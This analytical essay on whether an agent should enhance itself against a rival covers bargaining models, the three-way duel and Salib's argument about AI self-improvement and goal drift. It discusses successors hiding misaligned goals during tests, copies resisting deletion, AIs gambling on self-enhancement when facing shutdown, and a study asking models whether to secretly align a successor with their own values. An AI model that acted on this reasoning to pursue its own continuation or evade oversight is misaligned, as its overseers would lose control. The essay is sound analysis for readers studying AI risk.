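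Both sides also have to know how strong A has become. Baliga and Sjöström explain that when each side knows the other's strength, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will prefer it to war. If each side knows only its own strength, there may be no bargaining procedure that can guarantee peace. A strong side will settle only for a large share, but a weak side would then pretend to be strong unless claiming more also carried a risk of war. A recently enhanced agent is especially likely to have this problem, since its rival may still be judging it by its old record.

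### Why the statistics conflict

Statistical studies have not settled the dispute, and those Powell summarizes reach conflicting results. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss studied how international conflicts escalated between 1815 and 1965 and found that an even distribution of power was more peaceful. William Moul found the opposite in serious disputes among European great powers between 1815 and 1939, as did Woosang Kim in a study of great-power wars from 1648 to 1815. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship in disputes between 1815 and 1976.

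Two other studies looked at how power was spread among all the major powers, so they apply less directly to a pair of rivals. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that an even spread was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either very evenly spread or very concentrated.

Powell suggests that these results conflict partly because the studies ignore how the states had already divided the benefits. As the table above illustrates, parity would look safe and superiority dangerous in a sample of pairs that share benefits equally, but parity would look dangerous in a sample where one side holds four fifths of the benefits and usually has a similar share of the power. A researcher could therefore find opposite patterns in two periods even if the causes of war were the same in both.

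This is hard to correct because researchers would need to measure how much each state values the status quo. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman devised such a measure, but Powell shows that for states that neither seek nor avoid risk, using it amounts to assuming that every pair of states has divided the benefits equally.

The political scientist Lemke studied Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America and found that parity and dissatisfaction with the status quo were both associated with war, though how much they raised the risk varied by region. This is closer to Organski's theory than to the balance-of-power view. It also partly fits Powell's model, in which parity is dangerous when two states have divided the benefits unequally. But parity isn't dangerous in itself in that model, so it still differs from Organski's theory about what happens when a satisfied state catches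 up.

The studies disagree about whether parity raises or lowers the risk of war, so A can't use them to estimate how its own risk would change. It would do better to ask whether it already holds about as much as its new strength could win.

### Enhancement for defense

Even if A wants only to protect what it has, B may see A's enhancement as preparation for an attack. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the seriousness of this security dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

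The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for the two look alike, because a state that wants only safety then has to prepare in the same way as an aggressor. If defending is easier and looks different, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors, and they can tell if a state is preparing to attack. If defending is easier but looks the same, two states can still both be fairly safe, because arms that protect one add little to its ability to conquer the other. If attacking is easier but looks different, peaceful states can recognize each other, though they remain vulnerable to any state that isn't peaceful.

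In the bargaining model, A will accept no less than $p_f - c_A$, where $p_f$ is its chance of winning if it strikes first and $c_A$ is what it loses by fighting. B will let A have no more than $p_s + c_B$, where $p_s$ is A's chance of winning if B strikes first and $c_B$ is what B loses by fighting. Suppose A holds 0.2 of the prize, both chances are initially 0.2, and A would lose 0.2 and B 0.05 by fighting, as in earlier examples. A can raise either or both chances to 0.5.

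| What A improves | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 |
| Defense only | 0 | 0.55 |
| Attack only | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.55 |

If A improves only its defense, its demands stay the same and B becomes less willing to attack, so A's share of 0.2 is safer. If A improves only its offense, no division remains that both sides prefer to war. If A improves both, peace requires B to raise A's share to at least 0.3.

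Powell's model assumes that it makes no difference who attacks, but when the two sides are equally strong, who attacks can matter more than how they have divided the prize. If the attacker wins 70 percent of the time, A will accept no less than 50 percent of the prize and B will let A have no more than 35 percent, so no division keeps the peace. If the attacker wins only 30 percent of the time, defense has a strong advantage, and both sides prefer peace as long as A's share is between 10 and 75 percent, even though their shares may be quite unequal.

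An advantage for the attacker can also lead to a preemptive war, in which a side attacks because it believes its rival is about to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, and show that it can happen even when both sides would prefer peace. Suppose a side loses 0.5 if it stays peaceful while its rival attacks, avoids this loss if it attacks too, and gains 0.05 if it attacks a peaceful rival. A side that attacks also loses some amount between 0 and 0.5, whatever its rival does. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and each side knows only its own.

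The tenth of possible rivals with costs below 0.05 would attack even if they were sure the other side would stay peaceful. The risk of facing one of them raises the average value of attacking to 0.095 before costs, which makes attacking worthwhile for 19 percent of possible rivals. That greater risk makes it worthwhile for 27 percent, and so on until every possible rival attacks. Nine tenths of them would have stayed peaceful if they had been sure the other side would too.

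A therefore has to ask whether a planned enhancement would help A protect what it has without making A better at taking what B has, and whether B could check this.

- Fortifications that A cannot move pass on both counts. So does a repair to a flaw in A's own computer systems, if B can see that A has fixed the flaw and gained nothing else.
- Stockpiles of food and fuel help A survive a blockade, but they also let it sustain an attack for longer. B may reasonably want to know why A is building them up.
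- A shield against missiles looks defensive, but it also reduces what A would lose in a war that it started. If it lowered A's cost of fighting from 0.2 to 0.05, the least A would accept would rise from 0 to 0.15.
- Missiles that can only retaliate may deter B without helping A take territory. They fail the second test if B can't tell them from missiles meant for a first strike.
- Better reasoning fails both tests. An agent can use the same intelligence to plan an attack or a defense, and its rival can't see which it will choose.

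Self-enhancement that helps with almost any goal is therefore among the hardest kinds to make reassuring to B. A could improve a narrower ability instead, or let B inspect how it uses the broader one, but A would lose some of the benefit either way.

### The three-person duel

If A has more than one rival, catching up can be harmful even if it provokes nobody to attack early. The standard illustration is a duel between three people, or truel, which the economist Martin Shubik analyzed in 1954. In Futility Closet's (2010) version, A hits its target a third of the time, B two thirds of the time and C every time. They take turns in that order until one is left. Each may fire into the air instead of at a rival, and cares only about being the sole survivor.

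Any fight between the last two survivors is an ordinary duel. In Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, a player who hits with probability $x$ and shoots first against one who hits with probability $y$ wins with probability

$$\frac{x}{x + y - xy}$$

The first player either hits at once or misses, and if the other player then misses too, they return to the start. If A shoots first, it wins with probability 3/7 against B, but against C it gets only one shot and wins with probability 1/3.

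A does best to fire into the air. B then has to shoot at C, because C would otherwise shoot B, the more dangerous of its two rivals. If B hits, which happens two thirds of the time, A shoots first in a duel with B. If B misses, C kills B and A gets one shot at C. A's chance of surviving is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{7} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{25}{63}$$

B survives if it hits C and then wins the duel with A, with probability $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{7} = \frac{24}{63}$. C survives only if B and then A both miss, with probability $\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{14}{63}$. A is therefore the most likely to survive despite being the worst shot, and C is the least likely despite never missing.

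Shooting at either rival would reduce A's chance of surviving. If A hit B, C would kill A. If A hit C, B would shoot next, leaving A with only a 1/7 chance. A miss has the same effect as firing into the air. Aiming at C therefore gives A a 59/189 chance of surviving, or about 31 percent, compared with about 40 percent if it fires into the air.

If A becomes a perfect shot before the truel begins, firing into the air would get it killed. B, now the worst shot, would hold its fire, and C would shoot A because it would rather face B. So A shoots C, and B gets one shot at A. A survives only if B misses, so becoming perfect has reduced A's chance of surviving from 40 to 33 percent. B's chance rises from 38 to 67 percent, and C's falls from 22 percent to zero.

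The same reasoning gives A's chances at other levels of accuracy. The last column shows what happens if the rules forbid firing into the air.

| A's accuracy | A's survival if players may pass | If they must shoot at someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 40% | 31% |
| 1/2 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 34% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

If players may pass, A gains from every improvement until it overtakes B. B and C then no longer fight each other first, and C mainly targets A. A does best just below B, where it has a 72 percent chance of surviving. An agent that can't measure its rivals' abilities precisely would be wise to stop well below that level.

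If players must shoot, A's chance rises from 31 to 33 percent when its aim becomes perfect. A weak A benefits more from the option to pass than it would from perfect aim. But the rule matters less in Shubik's version, where chance decides who shoots next. Ferguson explains that the weakest player there does better by shooting at the strongest than by passing. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the best shot still survives only 30 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the middle player and 37 percent for the worst, because both others aim at the best shot.

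Ferguson also asks what accuracy the players would choose if they chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. In Shubik's version, the first chooses 0.5, the second chooses perfect accuracy, and the third chooses slightly less than 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 25, 33 and 42 percent. Perfect accuracy is a reasonable choice for the second player, so it isn't always a mistake to become the strongest. The third player does best because it can choose an accuracy just below the first player's, which can no longer change.

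The lesson fails when there are only two players. Archetti (2011), who uses the truel to explain why weaker types can persist in nature, notes that the better shot has the advantage in a duel. If A faces C alone and shoots first, perfect aim raises A's chance of surviving from a third to certainty. The lesson also fails if B and C agree to eliminate A before turning on each other. D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams found such pacts fragile in their 1997 survey of truels, which mathtourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarizes. Even so, an agent that stays weak is relying on its rivals not to cooperate.

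A more basic reason for caution in applying the result to states or firms is that they may attack for gain. Players in a truel gain only the removal of an opponent, so they shoot at the most dangerous one first. A state that wants land or money may instead attack its weakest neighbor because it is the easiest to rob. Even in a truel, weakness gives A only limited protection. If A's accuracy were 0.05 instead of 1/3, it would still be nobody's first target, but it would survive less than 7 percent of the time.

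Equal strength among three players can also keep the peace if each cares most about surviving, whether or not the others do. Suppose all three are perfect shots with unlimited ammunition who shoot in a fixed order. Whoever kills one rival becomes the only target left for the other, so Kilgour and Brams conclude that nobody has a reason to shoot first. This changes if everyone knows which round will be the last, because a player who shoots at the end no longer has to fear being shot in return.

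*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyzes truels of this kind, with perfect shots and a fixed number of rounds. In equilibrium, somebody always shoots, whether the players take turns or fire together. When they fire together, an agreement that all three hold their fire can be stable, but only if something enforces it. Three equally strong rivals are therefore safer if none can foresee a final opportunity to attack. An enhancement that lets one of them destroy both others at once would create such an opportunity.

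## Whether the enhanced agent keeps its goals

The calculations so far assume that A's goals stay the same when it enhances itself. If its goals change, A may have used its own resources to create another rival. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online essay, argues that if people can't reliably align a very intelligent AI, then an AI about as intelligent as a person can't reliably align an improved version of itself. The essay concludes that such an AI should not improve itself unless it can guarantee that the new version will share its goals.

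Salib develops the argument in much more detail. Here, "A's successor" means the enhanced A, whether it is a separate system or the same system with different code.

### Why a successor may want something else

Salib starts from the usual case for fearing advanced AI, which has three premises. Capability and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system can have almost any goal. Because of instrumental convergence, it is likely to compete for resources with anyone whose goals differ from its own. And alignment is hard. The first two premises don't depend on who builds the system, so they apply to an AI's successor as much as to an AI that people build. Salib therefore concentrates on showing that alignment is hard for AIs too.

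An AI that copies its objective function into a successor may create a competitor. The objective function is the formula developers use to score the AI's behavior in training. Being able to copy it seems to give an AI an advantage over people, who can't write down everything they want. But if the formula gives the AI credit only for paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same formula gets credit only for its own paper clips. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is better at getting it.

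A could avoid this by making both systems share a single objective function, or by retraining itself so that there is only ever one system. Salib thinks this would still fail, because A may not care about its objective function. In training, a system can learn to pursue something that only tends to accompany reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment he describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, in a place with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Salib compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, but people want food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution has not changed that.

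Suppose training rewarded an agent, A, for making paper clips, and A came to value bending metal. A retrains itself to make more paper clips, and its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores better on the objective function, but A would regard this outcome as a disaster because the successor uses A's metal for something A doesn't want.

Salib expects misgeneralization to normally result from training a capable system. Many different goals earn the same rewards in training, so a system will probably come across an unintended one first and then build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People, for example, don't plan their days by estimating how many descendants each choice will bring. To pass on its actual goals, A would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which is also one of the main obstacles to people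 aligning AI.

The argument is most convincing when A enhances itself by further training, since training gave A its unintended goals. It also assumes that A cares what happens after its current task, because an AI that only wants to finish that task loses nothing if a later version has different goals.

### Three capabilities and a predicted plateau

An AI will avoid a dangerous enhancement only if it recognizes the danger. Salib therefore considers when an AI would gain each of three capabilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning its successor. Its behavior depends on the order in which it gains them.

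| Order | What the AI does | Apparent danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk first, then gains the other two in either order | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Improves, sees the risk, aligns | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improves, aligns, sees the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Aligns first, then gains the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

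Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and last to align the improved systems. To recognize the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be able to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment comes last because aligned AIs are apparently rare among the possible capable AIs, so a researcher would probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at machine learning research.

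He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence it. An AI that capable would see the danger and refuse to go further until it had solved alignment. Humans, with about the same abilities, would have a chance to solve alignment first.

The orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement look more dangerous, but Salib finds some reassurance in them. They would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should be able to solve alignment soon. This is reassuring only if developers use the solution.

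The weakest step in Salib's argument is the assumption that an AI that sees a risk will act on it. Because people have written about the subject, a language model can explain why an AI should fear its successor, but it may not apply that reasoning to its own decisions. Salib also excludes tools that improve AI without understanding that they have goals. He considers them a serious danger but doesn't count their work as self-improvement. If such tools made most of the improvements, AI progress might not plateau even if every AI that saw the risk held back and, as Salib suggests, helped to hold others back.

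### Gans's economic model

Gans (2018) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, the strong can take whatever they want from the weak. An AI that wants paper clips begins with no power but can use resources to gain some. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it controls everything.

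Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. That specialist would be stronger than its creator and would want only more power, so it would take all the resources, including its creator's. The creator would then make no paper clips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does create AIs that research better ways to make paper clips, because those AIs have no power to take resources and avoid creating a power specialist for the same reason.

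The creator could try giving the specialist a safer goal, such as gathering resources for paper clips and then stopping. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain its job was finished and could not undo being switched off. It would therefore have a reason to keep gathering power in case its creator needed more.

Salib thinks Gans's assumptions are too strong, namely that an AI can gain power only through a specialist and that it can't align that specialist. Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can learn and still hold itself to its original goals, in which case it again takes everything. He leaves open whether an AI could do this, so A can't use the model to estimate how likely its own goals are to survive.

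Outside rivals are also a problem for the model. The AI gives up power because it expects to make at least some paper clips without it. But where the strong take what they want, something has to protect the AI's metal. Gans suggests that property rights could do this, with the AI getting its resources by trade. If a rival could take everything anyway, the AI would have nothing to lose by switching on the specialist.

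### Enhancements that might leave goals alone

Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper, posted on an online forum, objected that A could improve itself without retraining, for example by installing faster processors or more memory, or by connecting itself to a calculator or a search engine. Salib agrees that a slightly faster processor is probably safe. He is less sure about a large increase in speed, because a very fast mind would find the outside world slow and might solve problems in quite different ways.

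This reply seems to confuse goals with methods. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster may stop cooking and start proving theorems while still wanting the same things. The change is a loss for A only if A also values its present methods, as a system that has learned to value bending metal does. Salib makes the more practical point that an AI might have to build a factory to make its own chips, which people would probably notice.

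A could instead run many copies of itself. The copies would begin with exactly A's goals, but this may not help if those goals refer to A. Suppose A bends 100 paper clips a day alone, but only 60 when it works with three copies, for a combined total of 240. A is better off if it cares about the total, but worse off if it cares only about the clips it bends itself. Salib thinks goals that refer to the agent itself will be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. One reader suggested that A delete each copy after a single task and prevent the copies from making more copies. This would leave little time for their goals to drift, though a copy that wanted to continue would have a reason to resist deletion.

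Another suggestion was that A make small changes, check its goals after each one, and restore a backup if they have shifted. Salib replies that a successor with different goals would not want to restore the old ones. A could avoid this problem by testing the successor in isolation before giving it any power. But, as with the capability tests in Mohseni's model, a successor that would fail the test has a reason to hide its goals.

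An agent might be able to prove that a change to itself is safe. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers mathematical work on when idealized agents keep their goals and on how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. These results hold only under conditions that real systems may not meet. An AI that revises how it chooses its improvements may also revise its safeguards, so it has to recheck any earlier guarantee.

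Researchers are trying to measure goal changes in existing systems. The method in *SAHOO* (2026) combines several signs of drift and penalizes improvements that break a set constraint. But the survey also cites studies in which alignment results shifted over a short series of updates, and in which measures became less valid as the systems changed.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) illustrates how an agent could fool itself about whether its goals have survived. Researchers let language models modify themselves repeatedly, and the models kept the words for their core values through extensive changes. This doesn't establish that their behavior stayed aligned, and some of their intended improvements had no detectable effect on behavior. The models treated one generated conversation as decisive, without considering that another might have gone differently. An agent that tests its successor's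 goals this carelessly has little idea how likely they are to be intact.

A may also change its goals on purpose. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats Omohundro's prediction and adds that AIs will fix whatever they regard as flaws. An AI with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Its creators might see this as a loss even though the AI would not. A's concern is therefore whether its successor will act in ways that A would approve of now.

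Salib answers most of these objections by arguing that safe enhancements exist but are less likely to produce transformational gains. An agent with no rival can wait for a safe enhancement, but one that is losing ground may have to decide how much risk to accept.

### How much risk a rival justifies

Suppose A gets $V_0$ if it stays as it is and $V_1$ if it enhances itself and keeps its goals. If its goals change, assume for now that it gets nothing. With a probability $q$ of keeping its goals, A expects $qV_1$ from enhancing itself, so it should do so when

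$$q > \frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

In the earlier bargaining example, a weak A got 0.125 of the prize, and raising its chance of winning to 0.5 gave it 0.425. It should accept this enhancement if its goals have more than a 29 percent chance of surviving. An agent that already gets 0.40 should accept an enhancement that raises its share to 0.425 only if that chance is more than 94 percent. So a weak agent should take gambles that a secure one should refuse, even if both are equally good at aligning their successors. Neither agent needs a guarantee that its goals will survive, which the online essay calls for.

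These figures leave out what A gives up for the enhancement. If that is worth 0.05, the weak agent needs a 41 percent chance that its goals will survive, and the secure agent should refuse even if its goals are certain to survive.

A successor with different goals may be worse for A than nothing. If A wants to protect a forest and its successor wants timber, A could lose trees that its rival would have left standing. Writing $D$ for what A gets if its goals change, the condition becomes

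$$q > \frac{V_0 - D}{V_1 - D}$$

| What A gets if its goals change | Chance the weak agent needs | Chance the secure agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 92% |
| 0 | 29% | 94% |
| −0.2 | 52% | 96% |
| −1 | 79% | 98% |

The secure agent should be cautious in every case. The weak agent's decision depends much more on how bad a changed successor would be. If the successor would still do a little of what the weak agent wants, the agent can accept a very poor chance of keeping its goals intact. If the successor would do great harm, even the weak agent needs to be fairly sure that its goals will survive.

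A rival can raise or lower these thresholds. If B is also improving, A can't keep $V_0$ by staying as it is. Suppose the secure agent's share would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 without the enhancement but would still be 0.425 with it. The agent would then need only a 47 percent chance of keeping its goals, down from 94. But B may also respond to the enhancement, which can raise the threshold. If B matched enough of it to leave the weak agent with only 0.20, that agent would need a 63 percent chance instead of 29. If instead there were a 30 percent chance that B would attack before the enhancement was complete and leave the weak agent with nothing, it would need a 42 percent chance.

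B may have its own reasons to fear a powerful agent whose goals nobody chose. B can make A more cautious about enhancing itself by treating A better. If B raised the weak agent's share from 0.125 to 0.25, A would need a 59 percent chance of keeping its goals before it risked enhancing itself.

An agent that improves in steps should become more cautious as it succeeds. Suppose A can raise its share from 0.125 to 0.425 in ten equal steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of leaving its goals intact. The first step raises its share by about a quarter, which justifies a 10 percent risk. The sixth would raise it from 0.275 to 0.305, a gain of about 10.9 percent, slightly less than the 11.1 percent needed to justify the same risk. A should therefore stop after five steps. Salib predicts a similar plateau, but the level of this one depends on how much A already has to lose, not on whether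 A has reached human-level capability.

$V_0$ may be very low for an AI. Salib notes that people will probably stop running existing models once they develop better ones. An AI that expected this, and whose goals required it to keep running, would lose little by gambling on a successor. One of his forum readers made a similar point about AIs that face competition or the threat of shutdown. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that is safe without enhancing itself.

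### Whether a person survives merging with a machine

People who get brain implants to keep up with AI, as the neuroscientist Christof Koch has suggested, face a version of the same problem. The philosopher Susan Schneider discussed it with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* after he mentioned Koch's suggestion.

Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements. One product, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Even if the procedure is medically safe, she sees two ways it could end the customer's life. If a self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain kills the person, which she calls "brain drain." And if microchips can't support consciousness, the customer gradually stops having experiences, even if the resulting system behaves normally.

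Schneider leaves open whether chips can be conscious and has proposed tests to find out. But she is convinced that uploading a mind, by scanning a brain and running a copy on a computer, would not let anyone survive. In her view, the original person would die in the scanner, and the upload would at best be a double.

Survival and goal preservation are separate questions. The double might want exactly what the original wanted, while someone who survived with an implant might come to want something else. Salib sets aside whether a successor is the same individual as A, because he asks only whether it pursues A's goals. A person who mainly wants to protect a forest could take the same view and accept a double that will protect it. Someone who wants to see her grandchildren grow up can't, because her goal refers to herself and the double would see them instead. An AI that cares only about the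 paper clips it bends itself has the same kind of goal.

Whoever controls an implant could also use it to change what its user wants. Schneider warns that companies could sell people's thoughts and that dictators would have "the ultimate mind control device." If the supplier is the rival the person hoped to keep up with, that rival could use the implant to bring the person's goals in line with its own.

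Schneider's own choices fit the threshold. While healthy, she would choose only biological enhancements that don't damage the brain or change her abilities suddenly. If a brain tumor left her a month to live, she might try brain chips and hope that brain drain didn't occur. The chips would be no safer, but she would have much less to lose. She also worries that people will feel pressured to get implants to stay competitive at work or in college. That pressure lowers the value of staying as they are, so healthy people accept larger risks.

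### AI systems that help to build AI

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work of building better ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration at about 80 percent, though METR considered this figure very uncertain. In the published report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions.

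OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The company acknowledged that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

These figures show no sign of the plateau Salib predicted. But he predicted one only if AIs had some say in the matter, and so far people make the main decisions. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas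 de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

An agent that fixes a bug in a training run at a researcher's request has not decided that a more capable successor would serve its goals. It may have no goals beyond the task, or it may not connect the task with its own replacement. Developers also train these agents to do what people ask, so the agents might help even if their goals gave them a reason not to. They may still fall short of the AI in Salib's prediction, which can do every cognitive task as well as an average person. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring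 training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The three capabilities have appeared in an order that fits Salib's account reasonably well. Language models could explain the risk before they could do much AI research, and they now contribute to that research although nobody has solved alignment. OpenAI says that it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. But Salib also expected AIs that understood the risk to hold back, and the work they do on assignment can't show whether they would.

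Better evidence would come from systems that can choose whether to improve themselves, know that their goals might change, and can decline without penalty. The models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* had some control over when to stop. Claude stopped immediately, while GPT-4o continued for 101 rounds. Salib would expect a cautious AI to stop early, but a model that saw nothing worth changing would also stop early, so we can't tell from the number of rounds why a model stopped.

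*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) more directly asks a model to choose between aligning its successor with the official specification, possibly at the expense of its own preferences, and secretly aligning the successor with the model's own values. This tests whether the model states a preference for its goals to continue, which Salib's argument requires. But both options assume that the model can align its successor. To test Salib's prediction, researchers would have to make that uncertain and add the option of not building a successor.

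## Whether humans could keep pace with advanced AI

In the best-known proposal for matching a rival through self-enhancement, humanity is A and advanced AI is B. Some argue that if people can't reliably align advanced AI, they should make themselves more intelligent or merge with it.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described four options for humans in a world with AI far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He thought isolation would cut people off from progress. Living as inferiors might be unworkable beside machines that think so much faster, and would make human lives less significant. Chalmers preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thought matching the machines' speed and capacity in the long run would probably require people to give up their biological brains entirely, by replacing them part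 by part or scanning them into a computer.

Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. The company tests its implants on paralyzed people, but Musk has long described a larger purpose. Shen (2017) reported that he wrote that his aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other." In a 2018 interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and that people might meet the same fate. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) quotes him as wanting "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI." According to Verdict, he told the same audience that people would fall behind even if AI turned out to be benign.

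Musk has expressed the hope that enhanced humans could keep up with AI, and also that joining AI to human brains would align it, because it would no longer be a separate party with its own goals. But joining two systems doesn't determine whose goals the result pursues, and an implant could change its user's goals as easily as it carries them out.

### Why growth rates matter more than levels

Suppose B's capability doubles every $T$ months and A's doubles every $S$ months, with $S$ longer than $T$. If they start out equal, then after $t$ months B's capability divided by A's is

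$$2^{\,t/T - t/S}$$

This ratio doubles every $TS/(S-T)$ months and has no upper limit. If A enhances itself once, multiplying its capability by $k$, the ratio falls by a factor of $k$ and then goes back to doubling at the same pace. The enhancement therefore buys A a fixed delay:

$$\frac{TS}{S-T}\,\log_2 k$$

As an invented example, suppose B's capability doubles every 4 months and A's every 24. The ratio of B's capability to A's then doubles every 4.8 months. An enhancement that doubles A's capability delays the growth of this ratio by 4.8 months, a tenfold enhancement delays it by 16 months, and even a thousandfold enhancement delays it by slightly less than four years.

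A could instead try to improve faster from then on. The table shows how many times as capable as A the AI would be.

| Time from start | No enhancement | One tenfold enhancement | A doubles every 12 months | A doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 32 | 3.2 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 years | 5,800 | 580 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10 years | 34 million | 3.4 million | 1 million | 1,000 |

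The tenfold enhancement puts A ahead for more than a year. But after about six and a half years, A would have been better off halving its doubling time. Only an enhancement that lets A double every 4 months keeps the ratio from growing.

How quickly A's chance of winning falls without an enhancement depends on the conflict's decisiveness. If each side's effort is proportional to its capability and decisiveness is 1, A's chance falls from 50 percent to 15 percent after one year and 3 percent after two. If decisiveness is 0.2, the same decline takes five times as long, but A's chance still approaches zero.

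The weakest assumption is that B's growth continues. If B stopped improving after two years, A would catch up ten years later without any special effort. Treating capability as a single number that doubles on schedule is also a simplification. A doesn't need to match B in every respect, since it may secure a tolerable bargain with much less capability if it can hurt B. But if B keeps growing faster in whatever respect matters to the bargain, A can't keep up through a single improvement.

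Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar result with a simple model in which AI grows exponentially and people adopt just enough enhancement to compete. Connecting brains to computers lets people keep up for a while. But Kitamura assumes that consent is valid only if people do the thinking behind it in their own brains. However powerful the computer, they can authentically consent only to as much as their brains can process, and AI eventually passes that limit.

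Kitamura's solution is to add brain organoids (brain tissue grown from stem cells), with or without a computer. The model lets this tissue grow without limit but doesn't estimate how quickly anyone could grow it. If AI started equal to one human brain and doubled every 4 months, a person relying on tissue alone would need the equivalent of about 33,000 brains after five years to keep up. Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids put the person's identity at greater risk.

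### What brain implants can do in late 2026

A brain–computer interface reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some designs also send signals back into the brain. Neuralink's implant has electrodes on fine threads in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software uses their signals to work out which movement the person intends.

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell its brain implant. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyzes them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people had taken part in the company's research by then, up from 21 in January. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting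 Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, which does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech.

Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that people with full use of their hands reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several Neuralink users have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink hopes to reach 140, a conversational speed, by decoding speech.

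These figures come from Neuralink itself, as does the statement that the device has caused no serious adverse events. The first user, Noland Arbaugh, had trouble when some of the device's threads pulled back from his brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that after the company made changes, 18 of the next 20 users had better signals.

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second in 2017. If the two measurements are comparable, the best rate took about six years to double. Progress could speed up. Paradromics, a competitor, reports more than 200 bits per second for its device in *Clinical Study*. But this benchmark apparently comes from animals, and according to Neurotech Reports, the company's first procedure in a person tested whether surgeons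 could place the device safely and record from it.

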